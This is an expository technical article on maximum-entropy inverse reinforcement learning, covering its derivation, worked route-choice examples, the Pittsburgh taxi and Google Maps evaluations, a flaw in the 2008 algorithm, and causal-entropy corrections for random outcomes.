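# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: fitting demonstrated trajectories by likelihood, and what this misses about safety

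## Learning from demonstrations and the problem of inferring a reward

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) is a method for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from recordings of their behavior, called demonstrations. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each situation and action together. It assumes that the demonstrator was trying to make the total of those numbers high. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method to model how taxi drivers choose their routes, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers around Pittsburgh.

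Researchers infer rewards because writing them by hand is hard. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and any pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Demonstrating how to drive is much easier than specifying these weights, which Abbeel and Ng did not feel able to do with confidence even though both could drive.

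### A driver with three routes

The usual model of a task that unfolds over many steps is the Markov decision process. For example, a driver might travel between the same two points every day and choose among three routes, 2, 3 and 4 km long. A *state* is everything relevant about the present moment, here the stretch of road the car is on. An *action* is a choice open to the driver in that state, here which road to take at the next junction. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. On a road map the transitions are certain, since a left turn always leads into the road on the left, but in a grid of squares that Abbeel and Ng used as a test, an action had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move instead.

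A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product:

$$p(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_t \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $I$ is the probability of the starting state, $\mathcal{T}$ the transition probability and $\pi$ the policy. The driver controls only the last factor.

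The *reward* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, and a cost is a negative reward. Many formulations multiply a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. (The three routes need no discounting.) An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms search for such a policy by trial and error, given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour.

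A road network has too many states to learn a separate reward for each. Ziebart and colleagues' map of Pittsburgh had over 300,000 road segments, so they described each segment by *features*, such as its speed limit, its number of lanes and the kind of turn leading out of it. The totals of these features along a trajectory, such as the miles of interstate or the number of left turns, are its *feature counts*. If each feature has a fixed weight, the reward of a trip is the weighted sum of its feature counts, and the learner has to find only 22 weights.

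In the three-route example, distance can be the only feature. Suppose six of the ten recorded trips took the 2 km route, three took the 3 km route and one took the 4 km route. The average feature count is then (6 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 2.5 km.

### Copying actions, or inferring what they are for

The simplest way to learn from these records is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, without inferring a reward. For the driver, the model would learn to pick the three routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The method doesn't assume that the driver is skilled or has any goal.

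The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. A small mistake can take the learner to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no data, so its next action is likely to be worse and it drifts further away. If it errs with probability $e$ at each of $H$ steps, and one error can spoil every later step, the expected loss can grow in proportion to $eH^2$. This was long a standard argument against cloning, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) weakened it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they proved that the loss need grow only in proportion to $H$ if the learner is trained to maximise the log-probability of the demonstrated actions. Their result assumes a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, and a model class that contains the demonstrator's policy. For demonstrators who randomise, they showed that quadratic growth can be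 unavoidable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even if the system under control is stable.

The better argument for inferring a reward is that circumstances change. If the driver moves to another town, the cloned policy is useless, because it consists of probabilities for junctions that the new town does not have. A reward of minus one per kilometre still ranks the routes on any map. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, make the same point about a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while a reward learner can learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs and apply it to streets the expert never used. They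 add that the expert's policy may be wrong for a robot whose body moves differently, even when both have the same goal.

Abbeel and Ng described the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and acknowledged that reinforcement learning presupposes this. They offered some evidence that the reward is succinct. On a 128 by 128 grid where a few large blocks carried rewards, their reward learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. But the test favoured the reward learner, which knew the transition probabilities in advance and had features that could express the true reward exactly.

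All of this depends on inferring the right reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car whose makers infer its reward from city driving without separating the drivers' preferences from the way city traffic behaves. The car may do well in the city but fail on country roads, which is the same failure people expect from behavioral cloning.

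### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They pointed out that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal, a difficulty that all later methods have had to deal with. The all-zero reward is always one of these functions. If every state and action earns zero, every trajectory totals zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

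Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A driver who always takes the 2 km route may dislike distance, or may like the bakery on that road. The ambiguity remains even when the demonstrator's complete policy is known, as it is in two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms. Gleave and Toyer point out that some differences between the candidate rewards, such as scale, never affect the best behaviour and can be ignored. Other differences do affect it, but perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited, which is where a reward was supposed to be more useful than a copied policy.

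As a heuristic remedy, Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This works poorly when the demonstrator is inconsistent, as in the ten recorded trips. With distance as the only feature, any negative weight makes the 2 km route the only optimal choice, and any positive weight makes the 4 km route the only optimal choice. Assuming that the driver always chooses optimally therefore forces the weight to be zero, which makes every route equally good and can't explain the driver's choices.

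### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate the demonstrator well without resolving the ambiguity in the reward. They assumed that the true reward is linear in known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $w$ holds the unknown weights. Because expectation is linear, the expected total discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted feature counts.

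Now suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose expected feature counts lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. With the weights scaled so that the vector $w$ has length at most 1, the difference in expected reward satisfies

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the second uses the scaling. The argument uses only the length of the true weight vector, so it holds whatever the individual weights are. Any policy that averages 2.5 km per trip does exactly as well as the recorded driver, whether the reward subtracts 1 or 5 per kilometre. The proof covers only rewards built from the listed features.

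To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a collection of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below $\epsilon$. Then either a person picks a good policy from the collection, or the learner mixes several by choosing one at random before each run.

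They also worked out how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's counts. With $k$ features, and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, it suffices to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For 15 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the bound comes to about 19,000 demonstrations, which is very cautious. In a driving simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng recorded a single two-minute drive in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, keep right if possible) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), and the learned policies recognisably reproduced all five.

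### Imitating the driver and learning what the driver values

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for IRL: acquiring a skill by watching someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system, such as a person or an animal, is pursuing. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies only to the first, and they stated that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

The weights learned from the "nice" drive show this gap. The demonstrator's stated aim was to avoid collisions first, then to prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road. The learned weight on collisions was correctly negative. But the penalty for leaving the road on the left was more than twelve times the penalty for leaving it on the right, although the stated aim did not distinguish between the two. During the two-minute demonstration, the driver had sometimes gone off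 the road on the right but never on the left. This difference in penalties does no harm to imitation, because the policy still drives much as the demonstrator did. But someone who read the weights as a description of the driver's values would wrongly conclude that the driver considered leaving the road on the left much worse than leaving it on the right.

A wrong reward is good enough for imitation if it produces good behaviour on roads like those in the demonstrations. The error can be serious when the aim is to learn what the demonstrator values, because people will then use the reward to plan in a new environment, predict how people would respond to a change, or judge whether an outcome is good for them. A close fit to the demonstrations does not reveal that the reward is wrong.

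Even for imitation, matching feature counts does not determine a single policy, because many policies have the same counts. The driver's six, three and one trips average 2.5 km, and so does an even split between the 2 km and 3 km routes. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would produce a third policy. Every reward it can try is a weight on distance, so every policy it collects favours either the shortest route or the longest, and to average 2.5 km it has to mix the two in a ratio of three to one. If the driver cares only about distance, all these policies are equally good, but they give very different forecasts of tomorrow's trip. The algorithm's mixture gives zero probability to the 3 km route, which the driver took on three days out of ten.

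Ziebart and colleagues chose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the counts and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Their method became the baseline for later work because it keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee and also gives every trajectory a probability, so researchers can compare models by how well they predict trips held back from training.

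## Scoring whole trajectories by likelihood

Many ways of dividing trips among the three routes give the recorded average of 2.5 km. The 2, 3 and 4 km routes have probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. These must sum to 1 and give that average, so $a = 0.5 + c$ and $b = 0.5 - 2c$, which leaves only $c$ free to vary. The even split between the two shorter routes has $c = 0$, and Abbeel and Ng's mixture has $c = 0.25$.

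Ziebart and colleagues chose the most spread-out of the candidates, following E. T. Jaynes's 1957 principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution, $H(P) = -\sum P \log P$, measures how spread out it is. It is zero if one route is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log 3$, if all three are equally likely. Any other choice would favour some routes over others without support from the feature counts.

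In the example, entropy is highest when $b^2 = ac$, or equivalently $b/a = c/b$, so each extra kilometre multiplies a route's probability by the same factor. For an average of 2.5 km, the factor is 0.434 and the probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. The driver's actual proportions were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### From matched counts to exponentiated rewards

The constant factor appears in every problem of this kind. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature counts of trajectory $\tau$, and $\tilde f$ the average counts in the demonstrations. The problem is

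$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

The standard way to solve it is with Lagrange multipliers, which attach a price to each constraint. Let $\theta$ hold the multipliers for the feature counts and let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

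$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

So $P(\tau)$ is $\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))$ times a constant that is the same for every trajectory. The probabilities have to sum to 1, which fixes the constant:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau'))$$

The sum $Z$ is the *partition function*. When reward is linear in the features, $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$ has the form of a trajectory's total reward, so Ziebart and colleagues read the multipliers $\theta$ as reward weights. Two trajectories with equal reward then have equal probability, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is $e$ (about 2.72) times as probable. The derivation doesn't require the driver to be pursuing a reward. Reading $\theta$ as reward weights is an interpretation, and it depends on the listed features being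 the ones the driver cares about.

For the ten trips, the weight is the logarithm of 0.434, or −0.83 per kilometre. Ten trips are too few to pin it down, since the standard error is about 0.46. Suppose a longer record of the same driver has 200 trips, of which 133 took the 2 km route, 49 the 3 km route and 18 the 4 km route. The average is now 2.425 km and the weight is −1 per kilometre, with a standard error of about 0.11. The partition function is

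$$Z = e^{-2} + e^{-3} + e^{-4} = 0.135 + 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.203$$

and dividing each term by $Z$ gives route probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These equal the recorded proportions, but the method guarantees only that the average length will match. The ten-trip record is the more usual case, in which the proportions agree roughly.

### Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood

A statistician could reach the same weights from a different starting point. Assume from the outset that drivers choose trajectories with these exponential probabilities, and look for the weights that make the recorded trips as probable as possible. For $m$ demonstrations $\tilde\tau_i$, the average log-probability is

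$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log P(\tilde\tau_i\mid\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$$

The first term is the average reward of the demonstrated trips. The second term, which is subtracted, grows with the rewards that the same weights give to all possible trips. Reducing the penalty per kilometre raises the reward of the demonstrated trips, but it raises that of longer alternatives even more, so the demonstrated trips can become less probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this log-likelihood.

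The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of the feature counts under the model, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta) f(\tau)$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected feature counts under the model. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the two are equal, which is the original constraint in the entropy problem.

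At a weight of 0, the three routes are equally likely, so the expected distance under the model is 3 km and the gradient is 2.425 − 3 = −0.575. Adding the gradient to the weight gives −0.575, where the expected distance is 2.636 km and the gradient is −0.211. The next two steps move the weight to −0.786 and −0.885, approaching −1. At a weight of −2, the expected distance would be 2.149 km and the gradient would be +0.276, so the next step would move the weight back toward −1. The average log-probability is −1.099 at a weight of 0, −0.833 at −1 and −0.993 at −2.

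This ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, because $L$ is concave. With one feature, the second derivative of $L$ is minus the variance of the feature count under the model, so it is never positive. The same argument works with many features. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents the method as a convex optimisation and contrasts it with the maximum-margin approach, which looks for weights that make the demonstrations score much higher than every alternative and so introduces a bias into the learned reward.

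*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the same fit as a projection. Among all distributions of the exponential form, maximum likelihood picks the one closest to the demonstrations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_\tau \tilde P(\tau) \log (\tilde P(\tau)/P(\tau\mid\theta))$, where $\tilde P$ is the distribution of recorded trajectories. Each trajectory is weighted by how often the demonstrator took it, so a model scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to a common one. Probability on trajectories that nobody took worsens the score only by leaving less for the recorded ones.

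A demonstration can also be treated as a choice of one trajectory from all those available. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) takes this approach, using the same kind of model that researchers use when people choose between two answers. The paper's performance guarantee for MaxEnt IRL weakens as the number of available trajectories grows, and that number can be far larger than the number of features.

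In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) list three things the randomness in the likelihood model could represent: preferences the analyst does not observe, the driver's limited precision, or a mathematical device that keeps the problem well behaved. They warn that these interpretations imply different predictions when circumstances change. For example, the fitted weight is −1 whether the driver takes the 4 km route to run an errand or by mistake, but better signposts will shift trips to the shorter routes only in the second case.

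### Computing the gradient without listing the routes

Adding up three routes by hand is easy, but a real map has far more. A trip through 20 junctions with two ways forward at each has over a million possible routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route by using a technique similar to one for conditional random fields, a family of models for labelling sequences. The technique sweeps once backward from the destination and once forward from the start.

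To illustrate the sweeps, suppose the two longer routes share their first kilometre. At the first junction, the driver can take a 2 km road straight to the destination or a 1 km road to a second junction. From there, a 2 km road and a 3 km road both lead to the destination.

The backward pass computes a number $z(s)$ for each junction, which is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all ways of finishing the trip from there. At the destination $z = 1$. Everywhere else,

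$$z(s) = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\, z(s'_a)$$

where $s'_a$ is the place that action $a$ leads to. With a weight of −1, the second junction has $z = e^{-2} + e^{-3} = 0.185$. The first has $z = e^{-2} + e^{-1} \times 0.185 = 0.203$, which is the partition function again. Each road's share of its junction's total is the probability of taking it:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}\,z(s'_a)}{z(s)}$$

At the first junction the direct road has probability 0.665 and the other road 0.335. At the second junction the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269.

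The forward pass uses these probabilities to work out how often the model expects each road to carry the driver. One trip starts at the first junction, and 0.335 of a trip reaches the second. From there 0.245 takes the 2 km road and 0.090 takes the 3 km road. Multiplying by the lengths gives 0.665 × 2 + 0.335 × 1 + 0.245 × 2 + 0.090 × 3 = 2.425 km, the expected feature count that the gradient needs. The computing time grows with the number of roads and the length of the trips rather than with the number of routes. (For problems too large even for this, later methods estimate $Z$ by sampling.)

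A driver who can circle the block has infinitely many possible trajectories, so the sum $Z$ can be infinite even if every kilometre lowers the reward. At a weight of −1 per kilometre, each trip around a 1 km loop multiplies the exponentiated reward by 0.368. If a junction has two such loops, the sum over all ways of circling is finite, because 2 × 0.368 is below 1. If it has three, the sum is infinite, because 3 × 0.368 is 1.10, which means the number of trajectories grows faster with length than their exponentiated reward falls.

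Ziebart and colleagues knew of this problem and argued that the best-fitting weights must give a finite sum if every demonstration reaches its destination, but weights tried during fitting may not. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero during training. The Google team controlled these spikes by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. They proved that the loss is finite if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated road rewards, excluding the destination, is below 1, and infinite if it is above 1. They also started the backward pass with the reward of the best route from each point, which made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

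### Whole routes against single turns

Some earlier probabilistic methods, including Bayesian IRL, assign probabilities one action at a time. They make the probability of a turn proportional to $\exp(Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the reward of taking the turn and then following the best route to the destination.

Ziebart and colleagues showed the difference with a drawing of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. If the model scores whole paths, each has a probability of one third. In the action-level model, the two possible first turns lead to equally good best routes, so each turn gets 50%. The path with its own first turn therefore has a probability of 50%, and the two that share a first turn have 25% each. On the return trip from B to A, the same paths branch in a different order, so their action-level probabilities change.

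The literature on conditional random fields calls this *label bias*. Action-level models divide probability only among paths that branch off at the same point, so paths through regions with many branches get too little. The path with the highest reward may then not be the most probable. Ziebart and colleagues added that these models can lead to optimisation problems with several local optima.

Label bias also changes the inferred reward. Over the 200 trips in the example network, the driver made 267 choices between two ways on, one a kilometre longer than the other. Of these choices, 200 were at the first junction and 67 at the second. The driver took the shorter way 182 times and the longer way 85 times, so the best-fitting weight in the action-level model is $-\log(182/85)$, or −0.76 per kilometre. A model that normalizes over whole routes gives −1 for the same trips, so the action-level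 estimate of how much the driver dislikes distance is about a quarter smaller.

Multiplying the single-turn probabilities from the backward pass along a route gives exactly the whole-route distribution, so choosing turn by turn does not cause the problem. Tran and colleagues show that the value $z$ of each intermediate junction appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels, which leaves the exponentiated reward of the route divided by $Z$. The difference is that $z$ sums over all continuations, while $Q^*$ counts only the best one.

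Transport economists independently developed the same model, which they call *recursive logit*. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) write that one key difference is how the values are computed. MaxEnt IRL uses repeated sweeps, while recursive logit solves a system of linear equations, which is faster on large networks but generally does not work with nonlinear reward models.

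Treating all routes as equal competitors also means that minor variants of a long route can make a shorter one less probable. Suppose the 4 km route passes through a few side streets that give it ten variants, all 4 km long. Together they add 0.183 to the partition function, where the single route added 0.018. The probability of the 2 km route falls from 0.665 to 0.367, although the driver has gained no useful option. The action-level model would leave the probabilities at the first turn unchanged. Route-choice researchers have long regarded this effect of overlapping routes as a defect, and Tran and colleagues and Zhao and Liang describe corrections for it.

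In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) give a different derivation of the method that makes the hidden assumption easier to see. They start from a reference distribution over trajectories and find the closest distribution that matches the feature counts. On a road map, MaxEnt IRL's reference gives every trajectory equal weight. A related method, relative entropy IRL, takes its reference from a baseline policy instead. If the baseline is a driver who turns at random, the reference for the drawing is 50, 25 and 25%. So the equal thirds also depend on a choice to count trajectories one by one. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) concluded that whether to aim for the best actions or for the distribution over paths depends on the task.

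### The Pittsburgh taxi study

The 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers covered their 100,000 miles in 12 weeks and over 3,000 hours of driving. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the GPS traces to their map of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions, and split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a driver stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips because they were too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

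They assumed that the reward weights did not depend on the destination, so they could learn one set of 22 weights from trips all over the city. To save time, they fitted the weights over a fixed set of "reasonably good paths" for each trip instead of all possible paths. The Google team later described this approach as re-ranking a handful of candidate routes, and rejected it for their own system because the driver's route is often not among the candidates.

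Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination. The first comparison model predicted the fastest route. The second used maximum-margin planning, which produces a best route but no probabilities. The third was the action-level model, which Ziebart and colleagues tested twice, once with its most probable route and once with the route that had the highest total reward under its learned weights.

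| Model | Route distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of distance | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues reported the improvements as significant at the 1% level. But its margins over the next-best model were small: 1.05 percentage points in matched distance and 2.23 points in closely matched trips, or about 165 of the 7,403 trips. The action-level model, which also learned its weights from the drivers, already achieved most of the gain over the fastest route. The study split its data by trip within a single city, so it does not test how well the weights predict other drivers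 or other road networks.

The gap in log-probability looks larger. If these are natural logarithms, MaxEnt assigned a typical trip almost three times the probability that the action-level model did. This figure is harder to interpret because it comes from the training trips according to the paper's text, but from the withheld trips according to the table's caption. The paper also does not specify whether MaxEnt's probabilities were spread over all paths or only over the reasonably good ones, which would have given it an advantage.

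A distribution over routes can also answer questions that a single best route cannot. For example, Ziebart and colleagues used theirs to guess where a driver was going from the first part of a trip. For a driver who started at A and has reached B, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{destination}\mid A\to B) \;\propto\; \frac{Z_{B\to \text{destination}}}{Z_{A\to \text{destination}}}\;P(\text{destination})$$

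where each $Z$ is a partition function for trips between the two places. If a driver has gone west, the ratio is tiny for destinations in the east, because continuing there from B would cost much more than going from A. The method therefore rules those destinations out without anyone having asked the driver.

### Later comparisons with rival methods

Ratia and colleagues compared likelihood fitting with least-squares matching of the demonstrator's policy and with MWAL, which matches feature counts. They used action-level likelihood, so their results are evidence about likelihood as a criterion but not about the whole-trajectory model. In a sailing simulator, when trained on 5,120 expert trips, the likelihood method earned an average reward of −11.76, the same as the expert. Least squares earned −1,630 and MWAL −15,440.

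The rival methods were better than one would conclude from these numbers alone. The least-squares policy agreed with the expert in 91% of states and the likelihood policy in 94%. But the simulator's reward put a weight of −100,000 on sailing straight into the wind, so a few wrong moves dominated the total. MWAL's score also rose to −395 when Ratia and colleagues computed the gradient with a different approximation. On two grid worlds, all three methods came close to the expert when the gradients were accurate, and the likelihood method did slightly better than the other two.

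The Google Maps study is a much larger test of the whole-trajectory model. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published application of IRL. The team trained on 110 million routes in total and compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. With rewards linear in the features, as in 2008, the results were:

| Method | Cars, exact matches | Two-wheelers, exact matches | Cars, average negative log-probability (lower is better) |
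|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-set penalties | 42.74% | 44.75% | – |
| Maximum margin | 42.44% | 46.87% | – |
| Action-level | 45.24% | 49.33% | 3.933 |
| MaxEnt | 45.21% | 49.14% | 4.441 |
| Receding horizon | 45.52% | 49.43% | 3.930 |

Both probabilistic methods beat maximum margin by two to three points. But MaxEnt no longer leads the action-level model, and the action-level model now has the better log-probability, reversing the 2008 result. Label bias does affect the action-level model, but it did not make that model worse at predicting routes here.

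The last row is the Google team's method, which considers all routes for a set number of steps, called the horizon, and assumes the best route after that. It is equivalent to the action-level model when the horizon is one step and to MaxEnt when the horizon is infinite. With a horizon of ten steps, it gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. The team suggested that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many options nearby and approximating the rest.

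Changing the form of the reward made more difference than changing the IRL method. A reward that combined a neural network with a separate term for every road segment raised MaxEnt's accuracy for cars from 45.21% to 50.07%. The study's main reported improvement, 16 to 24%, is over travel time with hand-set penalties, and most of it comes from this richer reward. The gain over the next-best IRL method was 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. Zhao and Liang also found that a neural reward model predicted taxi routes in Shanghai better than conventional choice models.

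### A flaw in the published algorithm

In a re-examination first released in 2020, Snoswell and colleagues found that the algorithm in the 2008 paper does not always compute the gradient of the model it is meant to fit. Ziebart confirmed to them that the published procedure is approximate.

Their proof uses an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, so actions make no difference. The 2008 forward pass then computes the same expected number of visits to every state, whatever the reward. But the model's formula gives more probability to trajectories with more reward, so its expected visits must be higher in high-reward states. The algorithm therefore returns the wrong feature counts for its own model unless all states have the same reward. A revised version from 2010 has the same flaw, which comes from a shortcut that Ziebart and colleagues took for environments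 with random outcomes.

Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm that tracks how much each trajectory length contributes to the partition function. They compared it with the 2008 and 2010 algorithms on FrozenLake, a 16-square game in which the player slides unpredictably on ice. They measured loss as the true reward a player would miss by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one, summed over all squares. From 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm's loss averaged 55, against 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for the 2010 one. It also fitted the demonstrations better, with a log-likelihood of −133 against −336 and −365. Its remaining loss came from demonstrations in which even the best player fell through the ice, and it dropped to zero when the researchers kept only successful games.

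They then repeated the taxi experiment with data from Porto, Portugal, using 19,359 trips on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule that always chose the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. Its distance match was about a tenth of the exact algorithm's and roughly as low as that of a model with random weights.

Random outcomes cannot explain the Porto result, because a turn there always leads to the same road. The result also differs sharply from the one in Pittsburgh, where Ziebart and colleagues matched 78.79% of the distance on similar data. They fitted their weights over a limited set of good routes, which largely excluded circular trips. The printed algorithm has no such limit. According to Snoswell and colleagues, it also requires all demonstrations to have the same length, but the Porto trips ranged from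 5 to 400 segments. Either the missing limit or the varying trip lengths could explain the Porto result, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

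## Actions with random outcomes

On a road map, a driver can choose a whole trajectory, because every turn leads to a known road. On ice, or in a helicopter in gusty air, the demonstrator chooses only the actions, and the rest of the trajectory depends on chance. A model that scores whole trajectories must therefore separate the demonstrator's choices from luck, but the 2008 method mixes the two. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced a corrected version, causal-entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer call the most popular formulation of IRL.

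### The 2008 formula and its price for luck

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues began by imagining that chance had decided in advance where every action in every state would lead. Let $o$ be one complete list of such outcomes. Given $o$, the environment is deterministic, so the exponential formula applies to the trajectories that $o$ allows. Averaging over the lists gives

$$P(\tau\mid\theta) = \sum_{o\,\ni\,\tau} P(o)\,\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta,o)}$$

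where the sum covers the lists that are compatible with $\tau$. There are usually far too many lists to add up. They therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every list, which leaves

$$P(\tau\mid\theta) \approx \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}\prod_t \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Each trajectory's score is now its exponentiated reward times the product of its transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer show the problem with this by moving the probabilities into the exponent, which gives $\exp\big(R(\tau) + \sum_t \log\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. A transition with probability one half then has the same effect as losing 0.69 units of reward, and a one-in-a-million transition has the same effect as losing 13.8. If an unlikely outcome adds more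 reward than its log-probability subtracts, the formula can make it very likely. But in a real environment, no policy can make a trajectory more probable than the product of its transition probabilities.

### The risky path

An example from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), which Gleave and Toyer simplified, shows how much this matters. A sure route leads through an intermediate state to a goal worth 1. A shortcut leads either straight to the goal or to a state worth −100, each with probability one half. With no discounting and no other rewards, the 2008 formula gives:

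| Trajectory | Reward | Probability of the luck | Score | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure route | 1 | 1 | $e = 2.718$ | 0.667 |
| Shortcut, reaching the goal | 1 | 0.5 | $0.5e = 1.359$ | 0.333 |
| Shortcut, reaching the bad state | −100 | 0.5 | $0.5e^{-100} \approx 10^{-44}$ | about $10^{-45}$ |

The shortcut therefore has probability 1/3. Replacing −100 with −1,000,000 would not change this, because the last row already contributes almost nothing. Following this policy in the real environment would lead to the bad state in one of every six runs on average and earn an average of −15.8, while the sure route always earns 1.

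The exact average over lists of outcomes does only slightly better. On the lists where the shortcut succeeds, both routes reach the goal and each has probability one half. On the others, the shortcut's probability is almost zero, so its overall probability is 1/4. The shared partition function is only part of the problem, because the exact formula also lets the demonstrator's choice depend on an outcome that nobody could know yet.

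Gleave and Toyer's version discounts future rewards. The sure route arrives one step later, so if the reward counts on arrival, it earns $\gamma$, while the shortcut earns 1 when it succeeds. The shortcut becomes the more probable choice when $1-\gamma$ exceeds $\log 2$, that is, when $\gamma$ is below about 0.31. The shortcut's true expected reward is lower than the sure route's for every $\gamma$.

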